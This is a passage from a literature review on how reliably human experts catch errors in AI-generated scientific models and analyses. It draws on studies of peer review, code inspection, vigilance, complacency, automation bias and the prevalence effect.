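SPELL's results are more useful as a guide to where an expert should look. The preprint identifies bottom-dwelling organisms, parasites and species with variable diets as the difficult groups. Repeated runs can also guide the expert, because SPELL grouped species almost identically each time (more than 99.7% consistency) but was much less consistent about their diets. When two runs give a fish very different diets, at least one must be wrong. A team could therefore send the interactions that vary between runs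 to a specialist first, although an interaction that is the same in every run can still be wrong.

### Predicting what a structure does

An expert who correctly recognises every part of a model may still have to work out how the parts behave together, for instance to judge whether a simulated outbreak ends at the right time. Psychological experiments suggest that people are surprisingly bad at a very simple version of this task.

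In *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?* (2009), Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman showed people a graph of how many customers entered and left a department store each minute. Most participants, many of them students at a leading technical university, could tell when the most customers entered. Many couldn't tell when the most were inside, even though that only requires finding the point where departures begin to exceed arrivals. The problem persisted when the researchers displayed the information differently, used more familiar settings or gave people more motivation.

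A common mistake was to assume that the total should follow the same pattern as the flow into it, so that the herd would be largest in the year with the most births. Suppose births peak at 60 in year 3 and then fall by 5 a year, while deaths stay at 30 a year. Births don't drop to 30 until year 9, so the herd keeps growing for six years after births peak. A reviewer who made this mistake could reject a correct model because the herd seemed to peak too late.

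The participants were not modelling experts and were not reviewing models. An ecologist who works with population equations every day should do better, and one who is unsure can run the model to check. Reviewers should therefore not have to simulate equations in their heads.

But that doesn't remove the need to reason about accumulation. Barlas's tests compare a model's behaviour under extreme conditions with what an expert expects of the real system. If an ecologist has seen what happens to starfish after a reef loses its coral, she can rely on that observation. If she has to work it out from birth and death rates, her expectation may contain this mistake about accumulation, and the model could fail a test it ought to pass. It is therefore worth asking an expert whether she has observed the behaviour or inferred it.

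### Peer ratings of ecological analyses

Ecologists have also rated one another's analyses. In *Same data, different analysts*, Gould and colleagues (2025) recruited 174 teams to answer set questions with two unpublished datasets. One question was whether blue tit chicks grow less when they have more siblings, and the other was how grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings. Peer reviewers then rated the teams' methods.

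The teams' answers varied widely. For the blue tits, the average result clearly showed that chicks with more siblings grow less, but individual results ranged from a strong effect to almost none, and a few pointed the other way. For the eucalyptus, the average effect was close to zero, but several results were far from zero.

Gould and colleagues found no strong relationship between reviewers' ratings of an analysis and how far its result was from the average. Analyses with extreme results were about as likely to receive a good review as those near the middle, whereas one might expect them to have poor ratings if reviewers could recognise an analysis that had gone wrong.

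This suggests that a reviewer's approval of a method may not be a good guide to its result. It doesn't prove that the reviewers were wrong, because the average of many analyses is not necessarily the truth. Suppose nine teams ignore the fact that nests in better woodland have both more chicks and more food, and a tenth takes it into account. The tenth result will be far from the average and will be the best of the ten. Reviewers who gave that team high marks would have judged well, but the comparison with the average would count against them.

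The teams were also running statistical analyses, which estimate how strongly one thing is related to another. A mechanistic model makes more specific claims, for example that crowding affects births but not deaths. A biologist may find it easier to contradict such a claim than to say whether a regression contains the right variables, but we can't tell from Gould and colleagues' result whether this is so.

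### Testing experts on models with a known structure

None of these studies measured how often experts correctly accept or reject parts of a generated model, so it is impossible to list the structural features that experts judge reliably. Because the hydrograph studies only provide evidence about curves, they do not support such a list.

Experts are probably at their best when a model contradicts a single well-known fact, as does a law of friction that includes the area of contact or a starfish model in which emperors do no harm to starfish. They need only remember the fact and notice the conflict. Matsubara and colleagues' study offers modest support for this, since its volunteers responded to structure when they had a correct equation to compare with. Noticing that something is missing is likely to be harder, because nothing on the page reminds the reviewer of it. Judgements about how several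 processes combine over time probably deserve the least confidence, unless the reviewer has run the model or seen the real system behave that way. SPELL's unstable diets suggest that the literature may not give experts a firm answer to remember about the strength of a link, as opposed to its existence.

An experiment could replace these guesses. Researchers would take a system whose mechanism they know and have an LLM-based pipeline generate many models of it. They would keep models that pass the same automated tests, some with the right structure and some with a wrong one. Specialists in that system would judge each model without knowing which were which. They would mark the links or terms they believed to be wrong, since someone who rejects a model because of a harmless simplification hasn't found its flaw. Researchers would also have to count how many models with the right structure each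 specialist rejected, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

Such a study could separate influences that the existing studies mix together. If only half the specialists saw the fit statistics, the study could measure how much trust in an equation depends on those statistics. Half could also judge the models before seeing any curves. Several people should review each model, because the hydrologists' ratings suggest that a single rating would depend as much on the reviewer as on the model.

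The estimate of how often experts catch flawed models also depends on how many flawed models they review. If specialists examined 40 and caught 24, the estimated detection rate would be 60%, but the true rate could easily be from about 45% to 75%. With only ten, it would be hard to tell a good reviewer from one who was guessing.

The hard part of testing experts' judgment is choosing the system to be modeled. If researchers invent one, they know its structure exactly, but nobody has any expertise to apply to it. Specialists do have expertise in real systems, though the researchers may be wrong about how those systems are structured. Famous laws and textbook organisms avoid both problems, but an LLM was trained on the same textbooks and may make few of the mistakes that matter.

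A good compromise might be a system that biologists have studied through direct intervention, such as laboratory populations whose births and deaths they have measured separately at different densities. The researchers could withhold those measurements from the pipeline and give it only the total counts. The pipeline would then probably produce competing models like the two herd models. A specialist who knows the species should be able to tell which is right, and the researchers could check her answer against the withheld measurements.

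## How many errors reviewers find

A reviewer should find it easier to judge a definite mistake, such as a plus sign where the model's description has a minus, than the plausibility of a debatable mechanism, such as crowding lowering births in a little-studied species. Researchers can also measure how well reviewers find definite mistakes by planting a known number and counting how many they report.

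### Checking analyses that AI wrote

Recent studies have tested people on AI-written data analyses, which are simpler than mechanistic models. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), marketing and sales professionals examined AI analyses of marketing data. The researchers gave them plain-language explanations of the code, told them repeatedly that the AI often makes mistakes, and asked them to find some. They still frequently missed critical flaws, including many that they needed no technical knowledge to recognise. An ecologist who can program should do better, but a warning and some familiarity with the subject aren't enough for a reviewer to catch critical flaws reliably.

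People who can program may overestimate how well they can check an LLM's work. In interviews for *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025), most scientists were confident that they could verify code from an LLM. Some did so by reading the LLM's own explanation of the code. This is circular, because the explanation can be fluent and still rest on the same misunderstanding of the task as the code. The paper contrasts the scientists' confidence with an earlier study, in which programmers reviewing ChatGPT's answers to programming questions missed errors 39% of the time.

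How hard an error is to find also depends on where it is. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment with two kinds of planted error. In the first, the code computes the right number, but the AI's sentence misstates what it means. In the second, the code skips a filtering step, so the sentence accurately reports a wrong number. Suppose an AI writes that coral cover fell by 20% on northern reefs. A reader can catch the first kind of error by comparing the sentence with the output, but to catch the second, she has to notice that the code never selected the northern reefs.

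In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists 30 minutes and an AI coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The researchers didn't plant an error in this main task, because they knew the AI would make one. The data didn't record who had left, which the researchers stated in the instructions. Unless the user intervenes, the agent makes up the missing label from the same variables it then uses to predict it. For example, it might label everyone who sends few emails as having left, then predict departures from the number of emails. The resulting accuracy is above 90%, but it doesn't show whether the model can predict real departures. Testing on held-out data wouldn't expose the problem, because the agent makes up those labels in the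 same way.

Of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model, 11 submitted one with this flaw. Those who delegated more to the agent completed more of the task but were also more likely to submit invalid work, while experts more often gave up some progress to examine the agent's work. The result is a realistic example of how a model can score well despite a definite mistake. However, 11 out of 15 isn't a detection rate, because the participants were building a model under time pressure and the company normally allows several days for the task.

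Even specialists may disagree about what counts as a serious error. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics judged 40 analyses without knowing that an AI had written them. Three reviewers judged each analysis against the same criteria, and at least two of the three found no major methodological error in 31 of the 40. Agreement between pairs of reviewers was only 0.30, where 1 would be perfect. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) found average agreement of 0.17 among journal reviewers on a similar scale.

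### Seven hours with published code

The largest recent experiment used real mistakes that experts had already found. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, gave published social-science papers, with their data and code, to 288 researchers in 103 teams. The participants ranged from graduate students to professors and had eight to ten years of coding experience on average. They were asked to reproduce some of the published numbers, look for coding errors and propose further checks of the results within seven hours.

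The researchers assigned the teams at random to work without AI, to use ChatGPT as they liked, or to do everything through ChatGPT without reading the paper or the code themselves. An error counted as major if it could affect the paper's claims.

| Team | Reproduced the published numbers | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 94% | 1.36 | 1.42 |
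| People using ChatGPT | 91% | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| ChatGPT with minimal guidance | 37% | 0.23 | 0.51 |

An average of 0.63 means that at least 37% of the teams using ChatGPT found no major errors in seven hours. The teams without AI that found at least one took almost two and a half hours on average to find the first, including time spent getting the code to run. An expert with one hour for a final review would have less than half that time.

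These counts can't be turned into detection rates without the total number of errors in each paper. The table shows an advantage for teams working without AI, but it appeared only among teams using the statistics program Stata. Among the teams with ChatGPT, those that used it less found more errors, but teams chose how much to use it, so other differences between them could explain this. ChatGPT ran on models from 2024, and the journal version, *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (2026), calls the result for the ChatGPT-led teams a probable lower bound on what AI can do.

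Rerunning the code did not expose the major errors, because code with a mistake in it gives the same wrong number each time. The organisers had reproduced every result before the events, and most teams did so again. More specific checks could have exposed the errors. The examples on the left come from Brodeur and colleagues, and the checks on the right are ones a team could write in a few lines.

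| Error | Check |
|---|---|
| A transformed rate of terrorist attacks is above zero for countries that had none | Require zero attacks to give a rate of zero |
| Countries have zero attacks for years in which the dataset didn't cover them | Compare each country's years with the dataset's coverage |
| A variable for people of colour gives "white" and "other" the same value | Tabulate the original categories against the new ones |
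| Misspelled names make one city count as several | List every distinct city name |
| A faulty merge of two tables duplicates some rows | Count the rows before and after |

Such checks are easy to think of once someone has found the error. The first and last are general enough to write in advance for any model, but the third requires someone who knows what the categories mean. Peer reviewers at leading journals had also missed the errors, which aren't rare there. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) cites a large reproduction effort that found coding errors in 25% of economics and political science papers, not counting trivial ones such as a wrong file path.

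### What journal reviewers miss

Editors at the medical journal BMJ measured how many errors reviewers find by inserting eight weaknesses into a sound paper and sending it to 420 reviewers (Godlee, Gale and Martyn, 1998, *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*). The 221 who replied found about two weaknesses each on average, and 16% found none.

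In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) repeated the exercise with 607 BMJ reviewers and three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that a review in this trial took just under two hours, so the reviewers weren't rushing.

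Reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. Most of the misses therefore can't be explained by reviewers finding one fatal flaw, which is enough to reject a paper, and seeing little reason to list eight more. The error that reviewers caught most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, which undermines the whole comparison. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection noticed it, against fewer than 40% of those who didn't.

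Training helped only a little. Schroter and colleagues had randomly assigned the reviewers to a face-to-face course, a self-taught package or no training. Both trained groups found more major errors than the untrained group soon afterwards, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later, according to a summary of the trial by ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes openness in peer review. Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. A team therefore can't expect a short course to make an ecologist a reliable code checker.

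A reviewer can also check a model in more ways than a manuscript. The BMJ reviewers could only read the manuscript, while someone reviewing the starfish model can remove the fish from it and see what happens.

### Reading against testing

Experiments on spreadsheets and programs are closer to this task. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, asked 60 undergraduates studying information systems to inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. The students knew their job was to find errors. They found 63% of them working alone and 83% in groups of three.

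That is a large gain, but smaller than three independent readers should achieve. If each had a 63% chance of catching any given error, all three would miss it about 5% of the time, and the group would find about 95% of errors. The students probably overlooked the same difficult errors, or lost some findings in discussion. A second reviewer is worth having, but multiplying the miss rates will overestimate how many more errors the group will find.

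*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1987) compared reading code with running it. The 74 participants, 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students, used three methods to look for faults in programs of roughly 150 to 370 lines. Code readers worked out what each part of a program did and compared it with the specification. Functional testers chose inputs from the specification and checked the outputs. Structural testers chose inputs to run every line of the program at least once.

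The professionals found more faults by reading than by either kind of testing, but the students did not show the same clear advantage for reading. Readers found more *interface faults*, where one part of a program passes the wrong information to another. In a starfish model, for example, the predation equation might receive coral cover where it needs fish density. Functional testers found more *control faults*, where the program takes the wrong branch, such as sending out control vessels when starfish numbers are below the outbreak threshold.

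*Comparing and Combining Software Defect Detection Techniques* (Wood, Roper and colleagues, 1997) reports a similar comparison with students. The three methods were about equally effective overall, but the best one depended on the program and its faults. Combining methods found considerably more faults than using any single method. This is a better argument for expert reading than the professionals' success in 1987, because it means reading is useful after testing even if it is no better than testing.

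### Mistakes in published models

Attempts to reproduce published models show what reviewers miss outside planted-error experiments. Tiwari and colleagues (2021), in *Reproducibility in systems biology modelling*, tried to reproduce the simulations of 455 published models of processes such as cell signalling. They reproduced 51% using the information in the papers, and another 12% by correcting apparent mistakes themselves or getting help from the original modellers. They could not reproduce the remaining 37%, typically because a paper left out parameter values or starting conditions, or printed equations that didn't match the results.

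All these papers had appeared in journals. Trying to rebuild and run the models exposed the problems, which took patience and some modelling skill but no judgement about whether the biology was right. In many cases, the modellers' own code may have been correct and only the printed version wrong. A pipeline that releases its code and every parameter value avoids most of these problems, though its written description can still differ from the code. The 51% of models that ran could still have had wrong mechanisms.

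Health economic models get closer review because public bodies use them to decide which drugs to pay for. *Problems With the Interpretation of Pharmacoeconomic Analyses* (Hill, Mitchell and Henry, 2000) covers 326 submissions from drug companies to Australia's scheme for subsidising medicines. Evaluators had found significant problems in 218 of them (67%). Of the 249 problems, 154 concerned the clinical evidence and 71 the modelling, such as its clinical assumptions or cost estimates. Only 9 were serious calculation errors, so checking the arithmetic alone would have missed most of the problems.

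*Assessment of technical errors and validation processes in economic models submitted by the company for NICE technology appraisals* (Radeva et al., 2020) is a later audit that looked specifically for technical errors. It covers the documents for 41 drug appraisals completed in 2017 by NICE, the body that advises the health service in England. Every company had carried out some validation before submitting its model, but only two of the 41 appraisals had no reported errors, and 20 had five or more. The most common types were transcription, logic and computational errors, each making up between a quarter and a third of the total.

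Software can find many transcription errors by comparing each number in the model with its source, and rebuilding a calculation independently can expose computational errors. Logic errors are more likely to need a reader to find them. The errors were important enough to appear in the final appraisal document in 8 of the 41 cases, and NICE recommended the drug in all eight. Definite mistakes are therefore common in models that companies have already checked, but the audit does not show that they often change decisions.

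### What people and AI reviewers each find

The study whose material most resembles a generated scientific model is *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026), which examined 72 projects from a graduate course at the University of Michigan. In each project, two or three students fitted a mechanistic model to a time series, for example from an epidemic in which not every infection can be observed. About five classmates with access to the code reviewed each project, and the instructor graded these reviewers on how well they identified weaknesses. Four versions of an AI reviewer based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then reviewed the same projects.

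The AI reviewers reported many mistakes in code that ran without error messages. One was counting recoveries where the rest of the model needed new infections. Recoveries rise and fall somewhat later than infections, so the curve could still look reasonable. Another was calculating the model's score on simulated data instead of the real data, which makes the score meaningless. The human reviewers had not raised these points, though several of them read each project.

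The students raised 271 issues that all four AI reviewers missed. For instance, the students noticed when a conclusion didn't follow from the results or when the data couldn't determine a parameter. In 40 cases they identified the change that would fix a problem, such as adding a compartment to a disease model to explain several waves. Only 15 issues depended on knowledge of the subject or the data's background. On average, each AI reviewer raised about a third of the issues the students raised.

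Nobody planted these errors, so the study can't give detection rates, and some of the errors that only the AI reviewers reported may be false alarms. The human reviewers were students, but experienced scientists in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) noticed a similar division of labour between human and AI reviewers. One wrote that a paper's human reviewers were very good and that AI did better only at checking the code.

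How many errors an AI reviewer finds depends heavily on how it conducts the review. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested the coding agent Claude Code on astrophysics papers with 177 inserted errors. The agent found 61% of them in a structured review and 29% in a free-form one. It found 91% of the numerical errors in the structured review, by writing and running short checks, and 42% in the free-form one.

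Combining AI reviewers also catches more errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. This suggests giving a reviewer of a starfish model a list of what the model must include.

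Litvak didn't count false alarms, which matter because someone has to check them. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. It also reported 316 mistakes in published AI papers, of which people confirmed 263, so about one report in six was wrong. An ecologist could rule out each false alarm in a few minutes if the reports point to particular lines.

Human expertise is most useful for catching mistakes that break a convention of the field. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on short functions that are wrong only by the standards of insurance, tax, aviation or finance. One function spread an insurance premium over a fixed 365-day year where the convention was to use the actual number of days. The detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the AI model and on how clearly the code itself indicated the convention. The fisheries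 agents that began natural mortality a year too early made this kind of mistake. An AI reviewer without the instructions might well have passed their code, while a fisheries scientist who read the relevant line would know when the deaths should start.

### Applying this to a generated model

A generated model of several hundred lines is about as long as the larger programs in Basili and Selby's experiment, so their finding that readers and testers catch different faults probably applies to it too. The percentages of errors found in these experiments apply less well. Researchers chose errors they could recognise, and LLMs may make different ones. The materials also contained many errors, and the reviewers were often there to look for them. A model that has passed its tests may contain one error or none, and people are more likely to miss things that are rare.

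The time available also differs. A reviewer can realistically spend seven hours on a reef simulator that will guide policy for a decade, but not on each of 60 candidates from an evolutionary search. With that many models, she would do better to read only the lines that depend on knowledge of her field, such as those on what starfish eat and when they breed, and leave units, row counts and arithmetic to software.

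She should also expect to be better at rejecting a faulty model than at finding everything wrong with it. Suppose a model has four definite errors and she has a 60% chance of finding each, independently. She will find at least one about 97% of the time, which is enough to send the model back. But she will find all four only 13% of the time, and on average 1.6 errors will remain after the team fixes the ones she reported. If her chance of finding each error were 30%, as is typical of the BMJ reviewers, she would still find at least one 76% of the time, but all four less than 1% of the time. So if she finds two errors in a model, the team should fix them and then have it reviewed again, preferably by somebody else.

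## Experiments on attention when people check automated work

Software removes the worst AI-generated models before an ecologist reviews the rest. Most of the remaining models may be sound, and the first thing she reads about each is that it passed its tests.

Psychologists have studied similar conditions since the 1940s, mostly in tasks like those of radar operators, pilots and radiologists. Attention can fade during a long watch. People may check a reliable machine too little, or follow its output when they should look for evidence themselves. They also tend to miss rare things. These effects have different causes, so a reviewer may be prone to one and hardly affected by another.

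### Attention during a long watch

During the Second World War, British airmen searching for submarines by radar missed more of them the longer they stayed on watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he built a laboratory version of the task. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, participants watched a pointer that moved one step a second around a plain white dial, and reported whenever it skipped a step. The pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in a hundred moves.

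*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a book about teams such as tank crews, reports that detections of skips fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. A 30-minute break after the first half hour restored performance completely. Telling participants to expect more skips at a particular time made no difference. Waiting for a telephone message while they watched made another group worse overall, but they improved sharply when the message came and encouraged them to try harder.

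Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*, but they still disagree about its cause. An observer may become less able to tell a skip from an ordinary step, may want to be surer before reporting one, or may stop paying attention. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, describe a 1960s experiment that helps to separate these explanations. People saw a row of six discs every two seconds and reported any row in which one disc was slightly larger. As the session went on, they tended to make fewer correct reports and fewer false alarms, but their ability to tell the two kinds of row apart didn't change. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, note that some recent studies also point to caution and lapses of attention rather than a loss of this ability.

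If caution is the cause, an ecologist at the end of a long day may still notice an odd term in the starfish equation but be less inclined to mention it, whereas if her attention has lapsed, she may read the line without taking it in.

The decline also depends on the task and tends to be worse when events come quickly. In several experiments with 6 to 36 sources to watch, people showed little or no decline over several hours, though they missed signals throughout. But in another experiment, with three displays, performance began to fall from the first signal. Making a task more complex can therefore remove the decline or make it worse, and *Vigilance and Target Detection* gives no firm rule for predicting which.

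### Monitoring a machine that usually works

*Complacency* means checking an automated system less often or less closely than its error rate warrants. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, studied it with 24 adults who did three jobs at once on a simple flight simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks. Their third job was to catch any malfunctions missed by a computer that monitored four gauges and corrected the malfunctions it detected.

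There were 16 malfunctions every ten minutes. For some participants, the computer caught a constant number of them, 14 for half of this group and 9 for the other half. For the remaining participants, it alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes. People with the changeable computer soon caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while those with the constant one kept missing most of them. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, gives the average detection rates as 82% and 33%.

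A rough calculation from these rates shows that a better machine can lead to more missed malfunctions if the person relies on it too much. A computer that always catches 14 of 16 malfunctions leaves 2 for the person, who catches about 0.7 of them, so about 1.3 go unnoticed. A computer whose reliability varies catches 11.5 on average and leaves 4.5, of which the person catches about 3.7, so only about 0.8 go unnoticed.

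Among participants whose computer's reliability stayed constant, those with the less reliable computer were no better at catching its failures. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form an opinion of an unchanging machine early and stop revising it. Malfunctions that participants missed also corrected themselves after ten seconds, so participants could easily remain unaware of them.

Calling these participants complacent may be a little unfair. The researchers had told them to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel because the computer would handle the gauges, though they also said it was not completely reliable. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, point out that prioritizing manual tasks can be rational when the machine seldom fails. Some researchers therefore compare how often people check with how often they should, instead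 of counting every missed failure as complacency.

In the result most relevant to model review, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people with only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. Complacency seems to arise when other work competes for attention. Putting the gauges in the middle of the screen did not prevent it in the attempts that Merritt and colleagues cite, so looking elsewhere isn't the only cause. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it.

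Automation also has benefits in these simulators. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people monitored the gauges more accurately when the computer took over the joystick task, though this advantage shrank with practice.

### Following the machine's output

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads to errors of *omission*, when people miss a problem because the system didn't report it, and errors of *commission*, when they follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. A reviewer makes an omission error if she overlooks an absurd predation term because all the tests passed, and a commission error if she agrees to delete a correct term because an AI assistant told her to.

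In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested that question with a simulated flight task. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 students took part. Half had a computer that monitored the systems and recommended what to do, and the other half had only the instruments. Everyone's instruments were accurate, so the students with the computer could always have checked it against them.

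When the computer failed to report an event, students using it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with about 97% for students who faced the same events without it. When the computer recommended the wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

Both groups faced identical events, so general carelessness doesn't explain the missed ones. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, makes this point but adds that the computer modestly improved performance on events it handled correctly, so whether such an aid helps overall depends on how often it fails. The participants were also students rather than pilots, and missing a warning put no lives at risk.

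In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on a standard scale of cancer risk, with a suggested category for each image. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI, but the researchers had prepared them. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

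| Radiologists' experience | Correct answers when the suggestion was right | Correct answers when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists did better than the others but still answered incorrectly more than half the time. A team therefore can't assume that a senior ecologist will be immune to wrong suggestions. The study divided 27 people into three groups, so its estimate of the difference between experience levels is imprecise.

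The wrong suggestions were also much more frequent than they should be in a hospital-approved system. Suppose inexperienced radiologists would classify 70% of images correctly on their own. By the percentages in the table, advice would improve their accuracy as long as fewer than about 16% of suggestions were wrong. In this experiment, 30% of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. The study shows how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence a specialist, but it doesn't measure how much harm a good system does.

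AI can improve mammogram reading in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women in the Swedish screening programme to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two people. With AI support, the programme found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and the reading workload fell by 44%.

Cancers appeared between screenings in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 without. If radiologists had been overlooking cancers that the AI missed, the rate should have been higher with AI support. The trial can't rule out automation bias in individual cases, but any harm from it was evidently smaller than the benefit of the AI.

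### When flaws are rare

The *prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and it occurs even without automation. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to checking luggage by X-ray. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, because they had learned that there was usually nothing to find and stopped searching too soon.

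The disc experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe gave a similar result with a simpler task. The researchers varied the share of rows with a larger disc from 2% to 36%. As the larger discs became more common, people correctly reported more of them but also raised more false alarms. This suggests that people adjust how much evidence they want before reporting something.

*Signal detection theory* describes this adjustment mathematically. Suppose the reviewer feels some suspicion about every model. Her suspicion follows a bell curve for sound models and the same curve, shifted up by 1.5 standard deviations, for flawed ones. This distance is her *sensitivity*, written d′. She rejects any model that makes her more suspicious than a threshold called her *criterion*.

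If she wants as many correct verdicts as possible, the best threshold depends on the ratio of sound to flawed models. Measured in standard deviations above the average sound model, it is

threshold = d′/2 + ln(sound/flawed)/d′

When half the models are flawed, the logarithm is zero and the threshold is 0.75. Two examples from the discussion of whether to put review last show how far the threshold can move. In the first, a careful team's tests leave 5 flawed models among 85, and in the second, a wide search leaves 50 among 60.

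| Models that reach the reviewer | Best threshold | Flawed models she rejects | Sound models she rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half are flawed | 0.75 | 77% | 23% |
| 5 of 85 are flawed | 2.60 | 14% | 0.5% |
| 50 of 60 are flawed | −0.32 | 97% | 63% |

The reviewer has the same ability in all three rows. With the strict threshold, she would pass more than 4 of the 5 flawed models among the 85, but she would make fewer than 5 mistakes in total. With the threshold of 0.75, she would miss only about 1 flawed model but would reject 18 sound ones.

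Counting verdicts this way treats both mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. If releasing a flawed model is 16 times as bad as rejecting a sound one, the best threshold for the careful team's 85 models returns to 0.75. The reviewer therefore needs to know how much harm a missed flaw would do.

Real people don't adjust their thresholds this precisely, and the rise from 7% to 30% in the picture search is much smaller than the change in the table. Practice can also have a lasting effect. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who first practised with frequent signals did better later than those who practised with rare ones, however common the signals were in the test. This is one reason to consider adding known errors to a reviewer's work.

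### Advice from language models

Recent trials have tested people using language models, which give explanations as well as verdicts. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual references. For half the physicians, chosen at random, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

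Physicians with the correct recommendations averaged 85%, and those with the flawed ones averaged 73%. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, the second group scored about 23 percentage points lower on those cases. That is a substantial drop, but much smaller than the radiologists' drop of 37 to 60 points. The physicians had about 12 minutes for each case and could look things up, which may have helped, but the tasks and scores were too different for a proper comparison.

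van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, treats this trial as a clear demonstration of automation bias. It does show that wrong advice leads to worse diagnoses than correct advice. But every physician had access to AI recommendations, so the trial can't show whether those with wrong advice did worse than they would have done alone. Nor can it show whether the training helped, because everyone received it.

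A number attached to a text can also change teachers' opinion of it. In *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, Du, Liu and Xian (2026) gave 214 university teachers the same Chinese course paper about online education. Each teacher first saw a report from an invented AI detector, with the AI-generated share of the content listed as either 7% or 87%. Some teachers also saw four ordinary sentences in the paper shown in red.

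| Report the teacher saw | Average mark out of 100 | Logical structure, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 7%, no red sentences | 73.3 | 4.5 |
| 7%, red sentences | 71.9 | 4.4 |
| 87%, no red sentences | 60.6 | 3.5 |
| 87%, red sentences | 51.6 | 2.9 |

A lower overall mark may be justified, since a teacher who believes that an AI wrote most of a paper can reasonably give it less credit for originality. The ratings for logical structure are harder to defend, because the argument was equally clear whoever wrote it. Highlighting sentences in red made little difference to the mark when the report showed 7%, but lowered it by nine points when the report showed 87%. The teachers apparently treated the highlighting as evidence for a suspicion they already had.

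Du and colleagues used only one paper and two very different percentages, and only 16 of the teachers had used an AI detector or similar tool before. Because every teacher saw a report, the study can't show whether "7%" made anyone more generous, which would be closer to the effect "tests passed" might have on a model reviewer. The study gives better evidence that a warning makes people harsher than that reassurance makes them more lenient.

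### When people ignore good advice

People can also do worse by relying on a machine too little. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with it scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians therefore gained almost nothing from the tool, presumably because they rejected some good suggestions or did not ask for them. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people defer to whatever an AI tells them.

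An experiment on hiring found that people can resist bad advice without understanding what is wrong with it. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, asked 260 people to choose job applicants using editable scores that supposedly came from an algorithm. For some participants, the scores were biased against an ethnic minority. When the researchers asked directly, about 60% of this group had not noticed the bias. But the group as a whole changed more scores than participants with unbiased scores did.

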